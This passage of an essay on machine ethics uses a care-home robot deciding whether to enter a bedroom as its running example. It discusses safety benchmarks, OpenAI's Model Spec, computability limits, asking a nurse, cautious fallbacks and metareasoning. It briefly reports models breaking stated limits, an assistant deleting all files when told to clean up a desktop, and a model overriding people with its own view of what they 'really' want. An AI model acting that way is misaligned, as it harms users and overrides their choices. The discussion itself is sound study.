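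The models did worse when they had to account for a robot's own body. In one task, the model is told that a robot needs both arms to lift anything over 10 kilograms and cannot lift anything over 20. It then has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. On 164 tasks of this general kind, the models broke the stated limits between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. Video was also hard. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56 per cent of the videos.

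All of these models date from 2025, and their successors probably do better. Jindal and colleagues also found that extra reasoning improved results, and that models they trained to reason about a robot's limits beat all the others on the safety tests. According to *ARC* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing robots at work, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 with a new test called ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* calls such a test necessary but insufficient, partly because it does not address what a particular robot is authorized to do at a particular site. For example, a model may contain detailed information about falls but have no way to determine whether a resident allows robots into her room.

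Answering questions about danger is also easier than acting in a dangerous situation. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot, and that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a robot could recover from one. If the care robot pushes the door into the resident, it has to respond to the injury, and none of the scores above measures whether it can.

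Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection. The model reasons about what its designers call the "long-tail" of commonsense constraints, while separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

### Defaults that people can override

Companies that train language models have gone back to writing rules as well. Some publish model specs, which are documents that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that developers around the world have begun to publish these documents, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

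OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides its rules by who can override them:

- Hard rules hold whatever a user or developer wants. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping somebody make a bomb.
- User-level defaults, such as being truthful and objective, give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Guideline-level defaults, such as those about tone, can also give way to hints in the conversation.

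When instructions conflict, the one with more authority takes precedence. If a user asks for a comic roast, the model should normally provide it, because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse. This resembles Horty's ranked defaults, with authority setting the priority. A care home robot could use the same structure, with a hard rule against filming in bathrooms and a default against entering a bedroom, which the resident can lift by calling "come in".

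Rules take effect differently in default logic and in the Spec. In default logic, a program computes exactly what follows from the facts, the defaults and their ranking. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people to read, while the model's behaviour comes from training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest text, it can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. A model may therefore break even a hard rule, which is one that no user has the authority to lift.

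OpenAI also deliberately leaves some matters to the model's judgment. Under its guidance on side effects, the model has to balance finishing the job quickly against considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and sparing people bad surprises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates the danger with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". No list of forbidden side effects would be complete, so OpenAI describes what makes a side effect bad and leaves the model to recognize one.

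OpenAI argues that written rules are useful even for models with good judgment, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values to make. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective test of success. A public text also lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended, and argue for changing it. OpenAI compares the Spec with a written constitution that needs case law to deal with unforeseen cases, a view of rules much like Wright's.

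### When the instructions run out

In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values: following what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

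Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the risk of a model inferring what people want beyond their literal instructions. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, but one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the person would respond to a consequence they had overlooked, and to raise that consequence with them. The model should not treat its prediction of their choice as a choice they have already made.

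This is a good argument for having the care robot knock and ask before it opens the door, but asking works only if someone can answer. When the resident is unconscious, the robot can rely only on its prediction, unless she or the home decided beforehand what it should do.

Mowshowitz criticizes the new examples in the Spec because many have answers that several considerations support, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The training cases for MedEthEx had a similar weakness, since they too fitted more than one rule. Mowshowitz also regrets that the guidance on side effects has moved from hard rules to user-level defaults. If a care robot followed a similar scheme, it would matter who counted as its user, because a visitor with that status could tell it to ignore what the door might hit, as long as no hard rule forbade this.

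He contrasts the Spec, which still consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. The Spec is closer to a generalist's design and the constitution to a particularist's, although neither is purely one or the other. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on reasons carried over to new situations better than training on examples of good conduct alone, which is some evidence for the emphasis on character.

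The robot constitutions suggest a possible drawback of emphasizing character. When the prompt swapped good and bad, agreement with people fell by 27.5 points under the short "Good Person" constitution and by only 6.8 under the long list of amended rules. The comparison is loose, because those constitutions were text in a prompt and Anthropic uses its constitution in training. But a care home that told its robot only to act as a good carer would rely heavily on the model's idea of a good carer, and would have few written rules to fall back on if that idea was wrong.

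## What a solution would have to deliver, and ways to need less of one

A care home can find out how good a robot's idea of a good carer is only by testing it. Each obstacle described so far suggests a requirement and a way to test it:

1. The robot gives the right verdict on exceptions that nobody entered. People who have not seen its rules or training data write new cases for it. Some contain a real exception and others only resemble one, because a robot that always went in would pass a test made up of emergencies.
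2. It overlooks no effect that breaches a duty. Testers set up hazards, such as a walking frame leaning against the far side of a door, and record whether the robot predicts the harm before it acts.
3. It finds the relevant facts within the time available. Testers choose cases in which a note about blood thinners should tip the decision, and present each one with and without the note. The robot's choice should change with that note but not with one about curtains, however long the file is.
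4. The rules it has learned hold outside the training cases. Testers keep whole kinds of case, such as floods, out of the training data.
5. Its stated confidence in an explanation matches how often it is right. Of all the thuds to which it gives a 15 per cent chance of a fall, about 15 per cent should be falls.

A robot could pass the last test without distinguishing falls from other thuds. If 15 per cent of all thuds are falls, it could give every thud a 15 per cent probability of being a fall. Testers therefore also have to check that it gives real falls higher probabilities than dropped books.

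A single decision at a bedroom door may depend on all five abilities. If the robot succeeded at each 95 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would get only 77 per cent of such decisions right. No test can establish that the robot never overlooks a harmful effect. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error.

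### How much of ethics is computable

Requirements that no computer could meet would be pointless. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) examines how quickly the computation needed to solve a moral problem grows with the problem's size under three kinds of moral theory.

Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes. Stenseke first supposes that the machine has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good any outcome would be. The machine consults it n times to find the best of n single actions. But the value of a plan can differ from the sum of the values of its actions. A painkiller and a sleeping tablet, for example, may each help a resident but harm her when taken together. The machine therefore has to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 sets of actions, and the order can matter too. Four actions make 15 sets and 64 ordered plans, while ten make 1,023 sets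 and about 9.9 million ordered plans.

Real machines have no oracle, so they have to predict outcomes from networks of causes. Calculating the probabilities exactly, or even approximating them, is NP-hard in general. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

Duty-based ethics seems to need much less computation. A machine with a stored rule for every situation can look up the answer in a single step, provided it recognizes the situation and somebody has stored the right rule. A machine could instead apply the Golden Rule, treating others as it would like them to treat it. Checking 20 possible actions against 50 preferences of its own takes 1,000 comparisons. This version gives silly results, such as forbidding a judge to imprison anyone because the judge would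 not like prison. If the machine instead considers 50 preferences for each of 40 residents, it must make 40,000 comparisons, which is still easy, but it also needs to know what every resident wants. Finding rules that would be best for everyone if everyone followed them is much harder. In game theory, finding a stable set of strategies that maximizes the players' total benefit is NP-hard.

Virtue ethics is about character, and Stenseke analyses only one part of it, the ability to learn. A machine that has learned the right response can give it quickly, so the main cost is in training. A result from learning theory gives a number of labelled cases, n, that is enough:

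n = (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ is the acceptable chance that the learner exceeds it. Suppose the care robot records ten yes-or-no features and its designer sets both ε and δ at 5 per cent. If the robot considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, the formula gives 14,256 cases, or about 14 for each possible situation. If it considers only the 59,049 rules that list conditions for entering, 280 cases are enough. The guarantee then holds only if a correct rule is among the 59,049, and it covers only new cases from the same mix as the training cases.

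Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", assuming that P ≠ NP. That is a fair conclusion about machines that must find the best answer to every problem, however large, but as he points out, this limit matters little when problems are small. A robot choosing among knocking, calling out, fetching a nurse and opening the door has 64 ordered plans, and a computer can compare them almost instantly. The robot's difficulty is that it has no source to tell it the value of each plan.

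### Can a machine guarantee a decision?

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will reach a decision. He relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

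Passamonti applies this to a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. The drone decides to strike an airbase and locks on to its course. Civilians then gather near the target, perhaps as human shields, and the drone must reconsider. If its calculations never end, it stays on course and strikes without having reached a new decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision, and argues that the halting problem makes it impossible.

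Turing's theorem rules out a checker that can tell whether any given program will stop, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program stops. A program that compares 64 plans and picks the best one stops after the last comparison. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes, so a limit on the number of words guarantees that it stops. Passamonti emphasizes that people cannot understand what such a network has learned. That makes its decision hard to predict, but people can still know that it will finish.

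An even simpler safeguard is a timer on a separate circuit that cancels the attack if the drone has not reached a new decision within two seconds. The drone in the thought experiment is dangerous because its designer made striking the default. A designer who chooses to cancel when in doubt has made a moral decision, even if, as Passamonti might object, the timer has not. A pilot makes the same kind of decision by resolving before take-off to turn back if the target is unclear.

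People also fail the standard the argument sets. Passamonti says that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but gives no argument for this. People sometimes freeze, faint or argue until it is too late, and nobody can guarantee with "absolute certainty" that a given person won't. Passamonti also lets the operator refer a doubtful case to a higher-ranking officer, which a drone could do too.

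Rice's theorem, a related result, is more troubling for machine ethics. As Stenseke explains, it implies that no program can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour, such as never entering a bedroom without permission. A regulator therefore cannot have a universal inspection program for robots, but it could limit approval to designs that engineers can verify. Verification is easier for a short list of rules than for a network with billions of weights. Bounded plans avoid the problem of never deciding, but someone still has to check whether the decisions are right.

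### Narrowing the setting

A designer can reduce the number of relevant facts by choosing a simpler place for the robot to work. If the home uses it only to mop the dining room at night, with the doors locked, the designer can list most of what matters, such as whether the room is empty and whether there are cables on the floor. Stenseke similarly compares a self-driving car, for which "do not harm others" largely means avoiding collisions, with a social robot in a classroom, which might cause harm in countless ways.

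The list works only while the room matches what the designer imagined. One night a resident with dementia may be asleep under a table, or the robot may hear a thud through the wall. The robot then has to recognize that it is no longer in the situation it was built for, and no list can cover every sign of that. Narrowing the setting also makes the robot less useful, because a robot that only mops an empty room can't help a woman who has fallen in her bedroom.

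### Asking a person

A robot that works among residents can refer hard cases to a nurse, but getting an answer takes time. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) models a similar choice between acting now and waiting for better information. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. A program can recommend a ventilator at once or spend longer calculating the probability that she is in respiratory failure. Treatment is the better choice if that probability is above a threshold. If she does need the ventilator, the benefit of using it shrinks with delay, so the threshold changes as time passes.

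For the care robot, suppose as before that an unnecessary intrusion does 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a fallen woman without help does 20. Going in is then better than staying out if the probability of a fall is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Suppose also that each minute of delay does a fallen woman 0.5 units of harm, and that the nurse gives the right instruction 95 per cent of the time. If p is the probability of a fall and the nurse takes t minutes to answer, the expected harm from asking is:

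p × (0.5t + 0.05 × 20) + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 1

The table uses the two probabilities from the earlier calculation about the thud.

| Expected harm | 15% chance of a fall | 56%, after an unanswered knock |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 3.00 | 11.20 |
| Go in at once | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ask, with an answer in 2 minutes | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Ask, with an answer in 10 minutes | 0.94 | 3.38 |

If the chance of a fall is 15 per cent, the robot should ask the nurse whether to go in, provided it expects an answer within about 8.8 minutes. An unanswered knock makes a fall so likely that the robot should go in without waiting for advice, even if the nurse would answer instantly. The nurse would occasionally tell it to stay out when the woman had fallen, and those mistakes would do more expected harm than the intrusions her advice would prevent. The robot should still call the nurse, because the woman may need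 more help than it can give.

Even if a robot can ask a person, it still has to judge what is relevant. If it sees nothing odd about water running out from under a door, it will not ask about it. When it does ask, the nurse may know only what it reports, and if it leaves out the blood thinners, her answer may be wrong for a reason she cannot detect. And if it asks about every noise in a building with 40 residents, she will take longer to answer the questions that matter.

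### Falling back on a cautious action

If nobody answers, the designer may want the robot to do whatever seems safest. For Arkin's weapon, that usually means holding fire. Stenseke remarks that the best way for a machine to obey "do not harm others" might be to do nothing at all.

Doing nothing satisfies a prohibition, but it can violate a duty to help. In Horvitz and colleagues' example, leaving the patient off the ventilator may lead to cardiac arrest, while using it unnecessarily may lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia. Stopping can also cause harm directly, so a robot lifting a resident out of bed should not freeze halfway if it becomes unsure what to do.

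One formal rule for caution, which Stenseke also discusses, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At the bedroom door, the worst outcome is 20 units of harm if the robot stays out and 1 if it goes in, so it goes in. But the rule ignores how likely each outcome is. A resident may have fallen without a sound, so the robot would have the same reason to enter every quiet bedroom in the building throughout the night.

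Small steps that are easy to reverse make better fallbacks. The robot can knock again, speak through the door or open it a few centimeters. Designers can also prepare a fallback for each task, such as lowering the resident back onto the bed before stopping. They still have to know what these steps will do. Even opening the door slightly can injure the resident if her fingers are in the hinge, and a voice from the corridor may terrify someone with dementia.

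### When to stop thinking

A robot also has to decide how long to think before it acts. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from their book, gives the value of a computation S as:

V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here α is the action that currently looks best, α_S is the action the robot would choose after S, and U is how good each action is. TC(|S|) is the utility lost to the time S takes. The robot does not know the result of S beforehand, so it must estimate the value of S. It keeps running the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, and then performs α.

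Suppose the probability of a fall is 15 per cent and no nurse is on duty. The robot's best action is to go in, with an expected harm of 0.85. It could first spend ten seconds analysing its recording of the thud, which identifies the cause correctly 90 per cent of the time, and go in only if the result is "fall". It would then miss some falls, with an expected harm of 0.15 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.30, and intrude on some women who are fine, with an expected harm of 0.85 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.085. The analysis therefore reduces the total expected harm by 0.465, to 0.385, while the ten-second delay adds only about 0.01, so the analysis is well worth doing. Proving that opening the door will not change the color of the walls has negative value, because it takes time and cannot change what the robot does.

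This calculation considers only the next analysis, which can make a robot stop thinking too soon. Suppose nobody has answered the knock, so the probability of a fall is 56 per cent. If one analysis indicates a dropped object, the probability drops to 12 per cent. That is still above the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the robot would go in whatever the result, and the analysis appears worthless. But if a second, independent analysis also indicates a dropped object, the probability drops to 1.5 per cent and the robot should stay out. Doing both analyses reduces the expected harm from 0.44 to about 0.20, while the delay adds only about 0.09.

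Hay, Russell and colleagues prove in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible rule also recommends continuing. However, the one-step rule can stop too early. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), Russell and Wefald avoided this error by defining the value of a computation to include the benefits and costs of the best computations that could follow it. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) calls the one-step assumption "untenable in general", yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

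The amount of thinking worth doing is also limited. Hay and colleagues show that, under the best rule, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the loss from each computation. When the probability of a fall is 15 per cent, perfect information would save the robot 0.85 units of harm. If each check adds 0.0125 units of harm, the robot should make no more than 68 checks on average. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, but in some problems a single case can take any number of checks because the evidence keeps cancelling out, so a robot in a hurry still needs a deadline.

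This theory gives a good answer to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking, but less guidance on what to think about. R2D1, Dennett's robot that listed irrelevant implications, could still waste time estimating the value of thousands of useless computations. A robot first needs some way to pick out a few promising ones, such as checking the medication record. The robot's decision about the fallen woman also depends on somebody's judgment that leaving her without help is 20 times as bad as an intrusion.

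### Perfection, or doing as well as people

Even with these measures, a robot will sometimes be wrong. Passamonti thinks that even a small chance of failing to decide disqualifies a robot as a moral agent. Stenseke thinks developers should aim for the best results possible with limited resources, and Arkin wanted robots that behave better than human soldiers.

Night shifts in care homes illustrate the case for holding robots to a human standard rather than to perfection. When one nurse is looking after 40 residents at three in the morning, the alternative to an imperfect robot may be that nobody hears a resident fall. If the home rejects every imperfect robot, its residents remain exposed to that risk.

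Stenseke offers a more theoretical reason to accept imperfection. His moral tractability thesis is that a moral theory should not require an agent to solve problems beyond its resources. This seems right as a principle about blame, since a carer who could not have known about a danger has done nothing wrong. It is less persuasive as a reason to use a robot, because a carer cannot help having limited abilities, but a care home can decide not to put a machine in situations it handles badly.

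A robot that matches people on average may still make different mistakes. Suppose carers and robots each misjudge 2 per cent of thuds. Carers tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague can often correct them. If 500 homes use the same software, it may make the same mistake in all of them. But once someone finds the mistake, a single update may correct it everywhere, which is impossible with 500 human carers.

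The standard can also differ from one duty to another. A home can demand perfect compliance with a ban on filming in bathrooms, because a robot without a camera cannot break it. No design can guarantee that a robot will make the right decision about when to enter a bedroom, so it makes more sense to compare the robot with people there. The home could give its night staff and the robot the same new cases and have residents and nurses judge the decisions without knowing who made them. The judges should look at the worst decisions as well as the average, because a robot that handles a hundred thuds slightly better than the staff may still leave one woman on the floor whom any of the staff would have helped.
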